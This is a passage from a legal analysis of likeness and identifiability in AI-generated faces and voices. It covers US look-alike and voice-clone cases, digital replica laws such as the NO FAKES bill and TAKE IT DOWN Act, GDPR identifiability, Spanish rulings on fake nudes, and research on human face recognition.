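Sixty is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation relies on two assumptions that are not quite true. It assumes that the invented face is as typical as a randomly chosen resident's, but a bland, average-looking face probably has more matches than an unusual one. It also assumes that the published error rate holds for this population and these photographs, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false-match rates for many algorithms differed between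 demographic groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred. A match also means only that the software cannot tell two faces apart at that threshold, and someone who knows the person well might be able to.

Even so, a pure resemblance test with such a threshold is unworkable, because every photorealistic picture of an invented person would be a likeness of dozens of real people. By the same arithmetic, if people generate 100 million invented faces, each resident will resemble about 100 of them and could claim rights in all 100.

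A stricter threshold, with a false-match rate of one in a billion, would reduce the expected number of matches to 0.06. But the software would also reject more pictures that do show the person, especially blurred or badly lit ones, including fakes that the victim's friends would recognise at once. Voice-matching software generally makes more errors than face-matching software, so a pure resemblance test would work even worse for a synthetic voice.

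A recognition test narrows the class of likenesses but still includes some chance matches. If each of the 60 look-alikes has 500 acquaintances and none of these overlap, 30,000 people, or one resident in 2,000, would see someone they know in the invented face. Among 100 viewers, probably none would recognise anyone, but among a million, about 500 would, and some would tell the person concerned. So a test that is satisfied whenever anyone recognises the person also fails for pictures that spread widely. Another criterion has to exclude accidental matches, such as the maker's purpose, the context, or the source of the face.

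### Look-alikes and sound-alikes in court

American courts addressed much of this question in cases about human impersonators. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Dior had staged a mock wedding for an advertisement, using real celebrities and a secretary named Barbara Reynolds, who closely resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Dior argued that the picture was of Reynolds, who had agreed to pose. If a picture depicts only the person who posed for it, Dior was right. But the New York judge held that the statute's words "portrait or picture" covered a close look-alike presented so as to suggest Onassis, and he barred the advertisement. Reynolds could still profit from her resemblance at parties or in drama, but not in advertising.

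The judge objected to the combination of the face, the styling and the people shown with it, and did not give Onassis ownership of every face like hers. A year later, in *Allen v. National Video*, a federal judge in New York considered an advertisement that showed a Woody Allen double beside cassettes of Allen's films. She declined to rule as a matter of law that the double's picture was Allen's portrait. She decided the case under federal law on misleading advertising, under which the test is whether the public is likely to be confused about an endorsement.

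*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) extended protection to voices. After the singer Bette Midler declined to perform in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the California statute did not apply, because it covered a person's actual voice and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the court held that, under judge-made law, advertisers may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

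Each of the court's conditions excludes some kind of accidental resemblance. For example, a singer who happens to sound like Midler is not liable, because the imitation must be deliberate. But the voice must also be widely known, so ordinary people don't have the same protection. This mattered little when only a celebrity's voice was worth the cost of hiring an imitator.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). A humorous Samsung advertisement set in the future showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The judges agreed that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the statute, but they let her pursue a claim under judge-made law because Samsung had used her identity and viewers would know whom the robot stood for.

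In 1993 Judge Alex Kozinski dissented from the court's refusal to rehear the case. He argued that the panel had turned a right against copying someone's features into a right against reminding the public of that person. In his view, the letter board identified White more than anything about the robot did, and she did not own the board. He also thought the ruling left too little room for parody, since a parody has to remind people of its target.

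Kozinski had the better argument about what a likeness is. "Recognising" someone can mean taking the depiction for that person or merely seeing whom it alludes to. Onassis's acquaintances might have believed she had attended a Dior wedding, but no viewer thought the robot was White. If allusion were enough, a newspaper cartoon of a politician would be as much a likeness as a forged photograph. American judges have not settled how broadly White's case applies, and plaintiffs often plead both kinds of recognition together. Bariach and colleagues cite the singer Ariana Grande's 2019 suit against the clothing company Forever 21, in which she alleged that a model looked "strikingly similar" to her and also wore clothes and a hairstyle like those in one of her videos.

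A likeness may not require a face. In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, Kevin Brophy sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover showing a model whose face was hidden and who had Brophy's distinctive back tattoo. The court left it to the jury to decide whether the figure was "sufficiently identifiable" as Brophy. In October 2022 the jury found for Cardi B, even though a designer had used a photograph of Brophy's tattoo. Strong evidence that an image derives from a real person therefore does not guarantee a win.

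### Avatars and cloned voices

Video-game companies were among the first to sell computer-made likenesses on a large scale. Electronic Arts filled its college football games with avatars that had no names but matched real players' height, weight, jersey number and position. Two former quarterbacks, Ryan Hart and Sam Keller, sued, and in 2013 two federal appeals courts each ruled for one of them by two votes to one. These rulings are weaker authority on resemblance than they seem, because in Hart's case the company accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that it had used his identity, and argued that the First Amendment protected the game. The judges found that the company had not transformed the players into something new, since the avatars did what the real players were famous for, in a realistic copy of the same setting.

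In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan claimed that a character in *Grand Theft Auto V* was copied from her looks, clothes and poses. New York's highest court held that an avatar can be a "portrait" under the 1903 statute. But it dismissed her claim because the character was a generic, satirical picture of a young woman at the beach, and nobody could reasonably identify it as Lohan.

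Voice cloning raises the same questions for people who are not famous. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two professional voice actors, recorded scripts for anonymous clients who, they say, assured them the recordings were for research or internal tests. They later found that the company Lovo was selling clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025, in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a federal judge in Manhattan let their claims under New York's likeness statute go forward, along with contract and consumer-protection claims. He dismissed the trademark claims because the voices were the product Lovo sold, not a sign of who had made it. He also rejected the argument that a clone's output infringes copyright in the original recording, since American copyright law allows others to imitate how a recording sounds.

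The ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, but it is still the clearest American example of a cloned voice being linked to a person by its origin rather than by recognition. Lehrman and Sage were voice actors for hire, so most listeners would not have known whose voices they were hearing. The judge-made right in Midler requires a widely known voice and would have been a poor fit. New York's statute has no such requirement, and the actors could trace the clones to particular recordings.

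In August 2025, a Berlin court ruled against a YouTuber who had used AI software to narrate videos in a voice like that of the actor known in Germany for dubbing Bruce Willis. The court treated the synthetic voice as it would a human impersonator's and found that its use infringed the actor's general right of personality, because a considerable part of the audience would take the voice for his. It rejected the defence of satire because the voice served mainly to attract attention to videos that advertised an online shop, and it awarded €4,000 as a notional licence fee.

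### Laws written for digital replicas

Since 2024, legislators have begun to refer explicitly to synthetic copies of people. Existing protection in the United States varied by state. One study, which Rijo cites via the Congressional Research Service, found that 35 states recognised a right of publicity as of 2020, and 25 have statutes on it. The main laws and proposals differ as follows.

| Law or proposal | What counts | The dead | Parody and satire | Status in December 2026 |
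|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Name, photograph or likeness, and a voice, real or simulated, that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" | Ten years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the right commercially | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them | In force since 1 July 2024 |
| California, Civil Code 3344 and 3344.1 | For the living, name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or products; for the dead, also "highly realistic" digital replicas | 70 years | Exempt in replicas of the dead | In force; replica rule since January 2025 |
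| New York, Civil Rights Law 50, 51 and 50-f | For the living, name, portrait, picture or voice in advertising or trade; for dead performers, also digital replicas | 40 years | Exempt in replicas of dead performers | In force; tightened in December 2025 |
| US Congress, NO FAKES bill | A "highly realistic" electronic representation "readily identifiable" as an individual's voice or visual likeness | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | Exempt if genuine, but never for sexually explicit replicas | Not law; blocked on the Senate floor in September 2026 |
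| Denmark, copyright amendment | Realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as face or voice | 50 years | Exempt unless the imitation is seriously harmful misinformation | Draft of 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |

The American texts define likeness by recognition, requiring that the person be "readily identifiable". Tennessee's definition of voice does not require a convincing imitation, but California's replica rules and the federal bill also require that the depiction be "highly realistic". That requirement answers Kozinski's objection, because a robot in a wig is not a realistic representation of anybody. Drafters outside the United States rely more on resemblance itself. The Danish draft refers to imitation, and the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act call for "appreciable" resemblance to an existing person.

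The origin of a replica still matters in the rules about tools and contracts. Tennessee extended liability to anyone who distributes technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. California's AB 2602 voids a contract clause that lets a replica replace work a performer would otherwise have done in person, if the clause doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union representing them.

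Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose the use of a "synthetic performer". The definition, quoted by the legal blog Byte Back (2026), requires the impression of a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". An advertiser therefore has to apply the recognition test to the performer it generated. It needs consent if viewers recognise a living performer, and otherwise it needs a notice. The 60 chance matches from the calculation matter little here, because most of those people are not performers.

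### The NO FAKES bill and accidental likeness

The federal bill would give everyone in the United States a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the 2026 version by unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The law firm CMS counts this version as the fourth in roughly three years and notes that the British government is considering a similar right.

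That day the committee also added a limit on accidental likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), nobody is liable for publishing a replica if its resemblance to the real person is "purely coincidental" and that person either has no public recognition or has a voice or appearance without commercial value. This limit would be unnecessary if "readily identifiable" covered only depictions made from a real person's data. The definition therefore depends on whether the person can be recognized, and the replica's origin matters in the exception.

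A games studio might generate the face of a minor character and learn after release that it looks exactly like a nurse in Ohio. The studio is not liable at first because it did not know, and the bill requires actual knowledge, or deliberate avoidance of it, from anyone other than an online service. An online service generally has to have received a notice. Even after the nurse writes in and the studio knows, it may keep the face, because the resemblance is a coincidence and the nurse is not famous. If the face turns out to be a famous actress's, the studio has to remove it or pay, even if the resemblance is a coincidence.

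How often that would happen depends on how many faces have commercial value. If 20,000 people in the imagined country of 60 million had such faces, about one invented face in 50 would match one of them by the software's standard. A studio that generated a crowd of several hundred extras could expect a few such matches. Fewer would be "readily identifiable" to a human audience, but a producer could not assume there were none.

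Coincidence may also be hard to prove. The bill gives no weight to a disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental, so the maker has to rely on prompts, reference pictures and similar records, which rarely cover what the model learned in training. If the nurse's photographs were among billions of training images, the model may have memorised her face without anyone at the studio knowing. It is unclear whether a close resemblance would then be "purely" coincidental, and the committee did not define "purely".

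### Likenesses of the dead

US states protect a person's likeness for very different lengths of time after death. According to Rijo, protection lasts 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and potentially for ever in Tennessee. California's rule followed a case about the actor Bela Lugosi. The state's supreme court held in 1979 that his rights had ended when he died, and in 1985 the legislature created a right for heirs, which it later extended to 70 years. Lugosi died in August 1956, so the 70-year term has run out.

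The NO FAKES bill defines an individual as a human being "living or dead". The heirs would hold the right for ten years and could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they showed public use of the likeness in the two years before each expiry. Keeping on sale a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable would count as use. This favours the estates of performers. A schoolteacher's family would lose control after ten years unless they had used the teacher's likeness publicly. The bill would also cover people who died before it became law, though the heirs of someone dead for ten years or more would have to register within 90 days after it took effect.

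New York treats dead performers differently from other dead people. Its 2021 law protected dead performers against digital replicas so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the performer was really appearing, though it allowed some uses with a conspicuous disclaimer. An amendment signed in December 2025 gave more weight to the heirs' consent.

A recognition test works poorly for the dead. As the people who knew someone die too, fewer people can recognise a depiction of that person, even though it still resembles the photographs it was made from just as closely. If protection lasts for a fixed term, courts don't have to ask who still remembers the person. Including the dead also increases the number of people an invented face could match by chance. A country with 600,000 deaths a year adds 42 million people over 70 years, which means 42 more expected matches for each invented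 face at a rate of one per million people. This is one reason to require registration, as the bill does for renewals.

### Style and parody

A performer's style is not a likeness under any of these rules, although the line is hard to draw for singers. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), Frito-Lay had hired a man to imitate Tom Waits's gravelly singing, and argued that it had copied only a style, which anyone may use. The Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict for Waits. Many singers can share a style, but the jury had found that listeners would mistake this voice for his. The digital replica laws lead to the same result. If a user asks for a "smoky blues singer" and listeners recognize only the genre, the voice is not anyone's likeness. If they recognize a particular singer, the voice is probably "readily identifiable", whether or not the user typed a name. Bariach and colleagues observe that models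 can also imitate a known artist's painting style, but these laws don't cover such a painting because it contains no face or voice.

Parody needs an express exemption because, as Kozinski said, it works only if the audience recognises the target. The NO FAKES bill exempts replicas used for genuine satire or parody, and for commentary, criticism and scholarship, as long as the use serves the public interest in such work. It also exempts documentary and biographical uses, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part. For uses outside these exemptions, telling the audience that a replica is AI-generated or unauthorised is not a defence, which sets the bill apart from transparency laws.

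Supporters of the bill include SAG-AFTRA, TikTok, and YouTube, which already uses its own likeness detection. Several senators of both parties voted to advance the bill but voiced concerns about free speech. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, a campaign page of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that fails to address the real privacy harms of replicas. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, predicts that platforms will remove lawful material to avoid penalties, which can reach $750,000 per work for a platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply.

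On 30 September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz blocked co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn's attempt to advance the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If a later version passes with the same wording, the older state laws would mostly survive, because the bill does not affect claims that existed on 2 January 2025. That would preserve Tennessee's Act and, by one day, California's rule on replicas of the dead.

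The U.S. Senate text gives some support to the critics' fear about removal. To keep its protection from liability, a platform that receives a valid notice must take the material down as soon as is feasible. The person who posted it can object, but only with a signature witnessed in person by a notary and a sworn statement explaining, for example, why the clip is parody. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, so a satirist's clip of a candidate removed in the last week of a campaign could not be restored until after the vote.

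## Identifiability: who must recognise the person, and from what

Laws on digital replicas mostly protect people who are "readily identifiable", but they rarely specify who has to do the identifying. Identifiability depends on the viewer and what that viewer knows, as well as on how closely the depiction resembles a person's face or voice. A badly blurred photograph of a man on his own doorstep resembles thousands of men, but his neighbours recognise him at once. A sharp portrait is a much better likeness, but it doesn't identify him to a viewer who has never met him and has nothing else to go on.

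### The viewer and the evidence

Suppose someone makes a synthetic intimate picture of a dental receptionist and posts it in a group chat. Her colleagues recognise her, but strangers in the chat do not. She also recognises herself, and might do so even if her colleagues did not, because she remembers the holiday photograph used to make the fake. A face-search engine, which compares a picture with faces collected from the web, may return her practice's staff page.

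Evidence outside the image can also identify her. If the poster adds her username or a caption naming the practice, strangers can find her within minutes. A uniform with the practice's logo in the image has the same effect.

If the person must be recognisable to strangers from the image alone, a law protects hardly anyone except celebrities. Counting every viewer and all evidence extends protection to practically everyone, because enough research will eventually identify most faces. The American federal definitions don't specify the viewer and limit the evidence mainly to the person's own features. European data protection law accepts almost any viewer and any evidence, but limits how much effort the identification may take.

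### "Identifiable minor" in American child-image law

One clause of the federal definition of child pornography covers a picture that someone has made or altered so that an "identifiable minor" seems to be taking part in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court left this clause alone in *Ashcroft*. Congress defined "identifiable minor" in the same 1996 Act. The definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, has three parts.

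The first requirement is that the person was under 18 when someone made or altered the picture, or that the maker used an image of the person as a minor. A 30-year-old woman therefore still counts as an identifiable minor if someone makes a picture today using a photograph from her school days.

Under the second part, the person must be "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark. The definition does not specify who must recognise the person, so recognition by an acquaintance would seem to be enough. The viewer only has to recognise that the picture shows an actual child, which is easier than knowing which child it is. The listed characteristics are all the person's own features and do not include a name in a caption.

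Under the third part, prosecutors do not have to prove the minor's "actual identity". Investigators often find pictures of children whom nobody can trace. Without this rule, an offender could escape this branch of the law by choosing a victim the police could not identify.

Image generators have made the second part harder to apply. In 1996 a face in a photograph was close to proof that the person existed, but now a face can look like an actual person's and belong to nobody. The definition covers only "a person" who was a minor at the relevant time, so its wording excludes an invented face, however lifelike. When nobody can name the child, though, a jury may have little besides the picture to decide whether the child exists. An original photograph on the defendant's computer would settle the question. Without one, prosecutors can instead use the "indistinguishable" branch, under which the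 defendant has to prove that no actual minor was involved.

### "Identifiable individual" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) reuses much of this wording to protect adults as well. It defines an identifiable individual as someone who "appears in whole or in part" in an intimate picture and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" is "displayed in connection with" it, again with a birthmark as the example. The 2025 definition does not waive proof of identity. Even if it did, prosecutors would usually need to know who the victim is, because the offence against adults requires a lack of consent and intended or actual harm to that person.

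The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Reputational harm requires an audience that recognises the victim, but a woman who finds a fake of herself may suffer psychological harm even if no other viewer works out who she is. She can then be the only viewer whose recognition matters. For minors, the Act requires intent by the publisher instead of harm, such as intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually.

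The phrase "in connection with" is ambiguous. If someone posts a headless picture beside a woman's profile photograph, her face is plainly displayed in connection with it. A name typed underneath is a harder case, because a name is not a face or likeness, and the Act's example of a birthmark suggests that "characteristic" means a feature of the body. A 2022 federal law that lets victims sue over intimate images also covers people identifiable "from information displayed in connection with the visual depiction". The 2025 Act has no such reference to "information". A defendant would argue that Congress left it out deliberately, and a prosecutor would reply that nothing distinguishes a person better than a name. The defendant's reading fits the words better, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

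Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the identifiable individual or someone authorised to act for them. A friend who recognises the person cannot make the request without their authority. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The person doesn't have to prove that the face is theirs, and a platform will rarely have a good way to check. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the picture later proves lawful, so a platform in doubt has good reason to accept the request.

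### The GDPR and the effort of finding out

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information relating to an "identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Under Article 4(1), someone is identifiable if others can identify them "directly or indirectly", for example by name, location data, an online identifier such as a username, or factors specific to their physical, cultural or social identity. Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, limits this test to "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the person or body that decides why and how to use the data) or by anyone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

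In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to the IP addresses of visitors to a website. The site's operator could not match the addresses to names, but internet providers could, and the operator had legal means of obtaining the match in some cases, such as after a cyberattack. The addresses could therefore be personal data for the operator. The court would have decided otherwise if identification had been illegal or had required disproportionate effort. By the same reasoning, a person in a picture can be identifiable even if different parties hold the picture and the name, as long as someone can reasonably bring the two together.

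The court refined this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), holding that data a sender can link to named people may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to make the link. A website that hosts a headless picture of a woman it cannot identify might rely on that ruling, but a classmate who uploaded the picture knowing who she is could not. The website's argument is much weaker if the picture shows her face clearly, because a face search takes seconds.

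Because Recital 26 refers to available technology, more people can become identifiable without any change in the law. In 2000, a stranger usually could not identify a private person from a clear photograph without a caption. Today, a stranger with a face-search subscription can often find the person's name if other pictures of them are online.

Personal data must relate to a person, and that person must be identifiable. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. If an invented face matches a nurse's by chance, the picture is not about her in content or purpose, so she would have to rely on its effect on her. The GDPR also does not cover dead people, or purely personal or household activity. The court held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the household exemption does not apply to publishing on the open internet.

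### Regulators and fake nudes

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, takes a very wide view of identifiability. *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), its guide to using other people's pictures in AI systems, lists face, voice, body, gestures, clothing, tattoos, surroundings and relationships as features that can identify a person, alone or in combination. A person can be identifiable without being named, after the image has been altered, or when recognisable only in the context where it circulates. The same criteria apply to real and generated images.

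The AEPD has applied this to children. In October 2023 a friend sent a girl a screenshot to warn her that a boy was sharing a fake nude of her on WhatsApp. He had taken the original photo from her Instagram story. Her mother complained, and the agency traced the boy, who was 13, through his phone number. In its *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento*, the agency found that he had processed her personal data without any legal basis, such as consent. It stressed that the picture joined a real child's face to somebody else's naked body. Because of his age, it issued a reprimand instead of a fine.

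The agency quoted the GDPR's definition but did not discuss who could recognise the girl, which was hardly necessary because a friend already had. Circulation among acquaintances was enough, even though the agency's web search for the picture in May 2024 had found nothing and the boy's parent said he had never posted it on a social network.

In a separate case from Almendralejo, the agency fined one of the boys involved €2,000, reduced to €1,200 because he accepted responsibility and paid voluntarily. According to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025), this was Spain's first penalty of this kind for manipulating images with AI. A criminal court had already given 15 minors a year's probation over the same events. The agency does not penalise every such case. AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* closed a case concerning pupils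 who had received a link to an explicit AI image of a classmate. Another AEPD decision with the same title ended an inquiry into ClothOff, an app that makes people in photographs appear undressed.

On 3 February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI over sexualised images of real people made with their chatbot Grok. ICO (2026) said it would examine whether the companies had used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built adequate safeguards into Grok. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It had not reached a view on any infringement when it announced the investigations, and it does not appear to have published an outcome by early December. Two weeks after the ICO, Ireland's Data Protection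 Commission (2026) opened its own inquiry into X and described the images as "containing or otherwise involving the processing of personal data".

Data protection law, unlike the American statutes, can apply because a person is identifiable in the input. The AEPD's guide treats uploading someone's photograph to an AI system as processing their data, even if the user never shares the result. A company that processes recognisable photographs of a woman therefore owes her duties, whether or not viewers can recognise her in the output. The household exemption may cover a user making pictures at home, but under Recital 18 of the GDPR it doesn't extend to companies that provide the means of processing.

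### How well people recognise faces

The legal definitions treat recognition by viewers as reliable. Psychologists have found that it is reliable for familiar faces but mostly unreliable for unfamiliar ones.

In *Verification of Face Identities from Images Captured on Video* (1999), Vicki Bruce and colleagues showed volunteers a good-quality video still of a young man and ten photographs taken on the same day. The volunteers had to pick out the man or say that he was absent. They were wrong on about 30% of trials, even with no time limit. Training does not eliminate such errors. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

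Viewers can also fail to see that two pictures show the same person. For *Variability in Photos of the Same Face* (2011), Rob Jenkins and colleagues mixed 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities and asked British volunteers, who knew neither woman, to make one pile for each person. The typical volunteer made seven or eight piles. Dutch volunteers, who knew the women, hardly ever split one woman's photographs between piles.

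People can recognise someone they know even in very poor footage. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Mike Burton and colleagues used footage of university lecturers from a cheap security camera. Students who knew the lecturers identified them very well, while students who did not know them did very poorly, as did police officers with experience of forensic identification. Recognition fell slightly when the researchers hid the lecturers' bodies or gait, but fell sharply when they hid the heads.

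All of these studies used authentic pictures. A generated face may differ from its source in ways that hinder recognition by acquaintances more than by strangers, so familiar viewers' advantage could be smaller for synthetic depictions. It is unlikely to disappear, since the students could recognise their lecturers despite so much distortion.

This matters in court because jurors are strangers to the victim. When they compare a disputed picture with a photograph of her, they are doing the same task that Bruce's volunteers failed three times in ten. People who know her give better evidence, as long as they recognised her without prompting. If a witness first saw the picture under a caption with her name, their testimony doesn't show that the picture alone identifies her.

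### Testing the definitions

Each picture in the table is assumed to have the sexual or intimate content that the American laws require and to show a real, living person.

| Case | "Identifiable minor", if the person is a child | "Identifiable individual", TAKE IT DOWN Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cropped out, nothing distinctive on the body | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the setting or the way the picture circulates gives the person away |
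| Face cropped out, unusual tattoo visible | Yes | Yes, if the tattooed person appears in the picture | Yes |
| Headless body, name in the caption | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |
| Blurred face that classmates recognise | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Clear face of a private person known only to friends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice with no picture | No | No | Yes |

The experiment with the lecturers suggests that cropping is very effective at preventing recognition, but it removes only one kind of evidence. A former partner may know the bedroom in the background. That could be enough under the GDPR, but under the American definitions a bedroom is not a characteristic of the person. A tattoo is such a characteristic, and it identifies a person in the same way as the birthmark mentioned in the statutes. However, software can copy a tattoo onto an invented body, and it is unclear whether the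 tattoo's owner then "appears in part". Brophy lost his suit over a copied tattoo, but he sued under likeness law.

In the caption case, the picture's origin can change the legal result but not the harm, since the woman's neighbours will draw the same conclusion whether or not the picture is authentic. If the headless picture is authentic, part of her appears in it, and the argument is about whether a typed name counts as a distinguishing characteristic. If the body is invented, no part of her appears, so the Act probably doesn't apply, whatever the caption. European law applies to both pictures, because the poster has attached a claim about her body to her name.

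Blurring protects people less than its users may expect. Karen Lander and colleagues found in 2001 that viewers could still recognise some famous faces after blurring or pixelation, and did better with moving clips than with stills. A court could read "recognizable" to include recognition by classmates, or could hold that a face too blurred for a stranger to recognise is not on display. The AEPD's guide avoids this problem because recognition by anyone counts, even from an altered image and through any combination of clues.

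A private person's face is an easy case, although many claims by private people failed under older likeness law. Neither American definition requires the person to be famous or their likeness to have market value. A displayed face is enough, and friends who recognise it can testify.

Both statutes cover only visual depictions, so they exclude audio, even though people can recognise someone from a cloned voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a clone and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. A person whose voice is cloned in a fake sexual recording would have to turn to other laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act or the GDPR.

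### Recognition by acquaintances

The argument for counting recognition by acquaintances is that the harm occurs among them. The girl in the Spanish case went to school with people who knew her face, and strangers' opinions of the picture did not matter to her. The research also shows that only acquaintances reliably recognise private people. A test based on recognition by the general public would therefore protect actors but exclude pupils, nurses and former partners, who have far less power to respond to fakes.

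Critics object that makers cannot foresee who will recognise whom. English defamation law faced this problem in *Hulton v Jones* (1910). A newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a misbehaving churchwarden called Artemus Jones, a name it said it had invented. A barrister of that name sued, and friends testified that they had taken the story to be about him. The House of Lords upheld his damages of £1,750, holding that it was no defence that the newspaper had not intended to refer to him.

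Ninety years later, in *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a High Court judge declined to extend that rule to pictures. A newspaper had run an advertisement for an adult website showing a model who happened to look very like the claimant. She said people who knew her had thought the model was her. The judge held that strict liability for an accidental look-alike would interfere unjustifiably with freedom of expression, because publishers cannot check whether a picture resembles someone they don't know of. The objection is even stronger for invented faces, which resemble large numbers of strangers by chance.

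The best reply is to keep the definition of identifiability broad and limit liability to people at fault. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes only those who "knowingly publish" a forgery of an identifiable individual. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court read "knowingly" in an identity-theft law to mean that the defendant must know that the number he used belonged to a real person. If courts read the 2025 Act the same way, someone who publishes an invented face, believing it to be invented, commits no offence even if neighbours of a look-alike think it shows her. Most people who make fakes of real people could not use this defence. The boy in Spain began with a photograph of a girl whose profile he had visited, and he could easily foresee that people who knew her would recognise her.

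That reply works less well for people who repost pictures. A man who finds a fake on a forum and reposts it may not know whether the woman exists, so a knowledge requirement would often protect him even when her colleagues see his post. Removal on request covers part of this gap, because it requires no fault and starts when the woman complains. It also allows mistaken and dishonest claims, since a person can sincerely see herself in a stranger's picture and the platform can seldom tell. Requiring complainants to name the source photograph, if they know it, would filter out some of those claims. But a victim who has never seen that photograph could not comply, so the rule would have to let her rely instead on testimony from people who know her.

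## Composites: images made from several people

On 9 November 2026 an account on X posted pictures that appeared to show the singer Miley Cyrus several sizes larger than usual, and asked how her body had changed so fast. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Cyrus's face had replaced that of the writer and actress Lena Dunham in a paparazzi photograph. Viewers recognised Cyrus, but most of the picture was an authentic photograph of Dunham.

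Most definitions assume that a picture shows one person from one source. A composite draws on several people in one of three ways. In a joined composite, one person's face sits on another person's body, as in the Cyrus picture. In a blended composite, software averages the features of two or more people into one face. A statistical composite comes from a model trained on thousands or millions of faces and does not copy any particular one.

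### The morphed-image rulings

American courts have considered joined composites mainly in cases on morphed images, in which someone alters a real child's photograph so that the child seems to be in a sexual scene. The federal clause on pictures modified to show an "identifiable minor" covers these images, and the Supreme Court did not rule on that clause in *Ashcroft*. Its constitutionality is in doubt because nobody abused the child to make the picture. In that respect the picture resembles an image of an invented child, but the child is real and other people can recognise her.

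In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered images in which Hotaling had put the faces of six girls on the bodies of adult women. He had added the girls' real names to many of the pictures. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the images, because the girls were identifiable and faced damage to their reputations and the distress of knowing how he had used their faces.

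In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the families of two girls sued Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and expert witness who had altered stock photographs of the girls to show courts how hard it was to tell real abuse images from fakes. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, upheld an award of $300,000. It reasoned that a ban on morphed images poses little threat to serious art. A director filming *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, can cast a young-looking adult instead of using a real child's face.

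The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). It relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to exclude videos of animal cruelty from First Amendment protection. The justices explained that child pornography was a special case because its market was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children. Anderson had put a girl's face on an adult's body, so making his picture involved no such abuse, and the Eighth Circuit treated it as protected speech. Nine years earlier, in *United States v. Bach*, the same court had upheld a conviction for a picture that joined one child's face to another child's body. The court still ruled against Anderson, finding that the government's interest in protecting the girl was strong enough to justify punishing him for distributing the picture.

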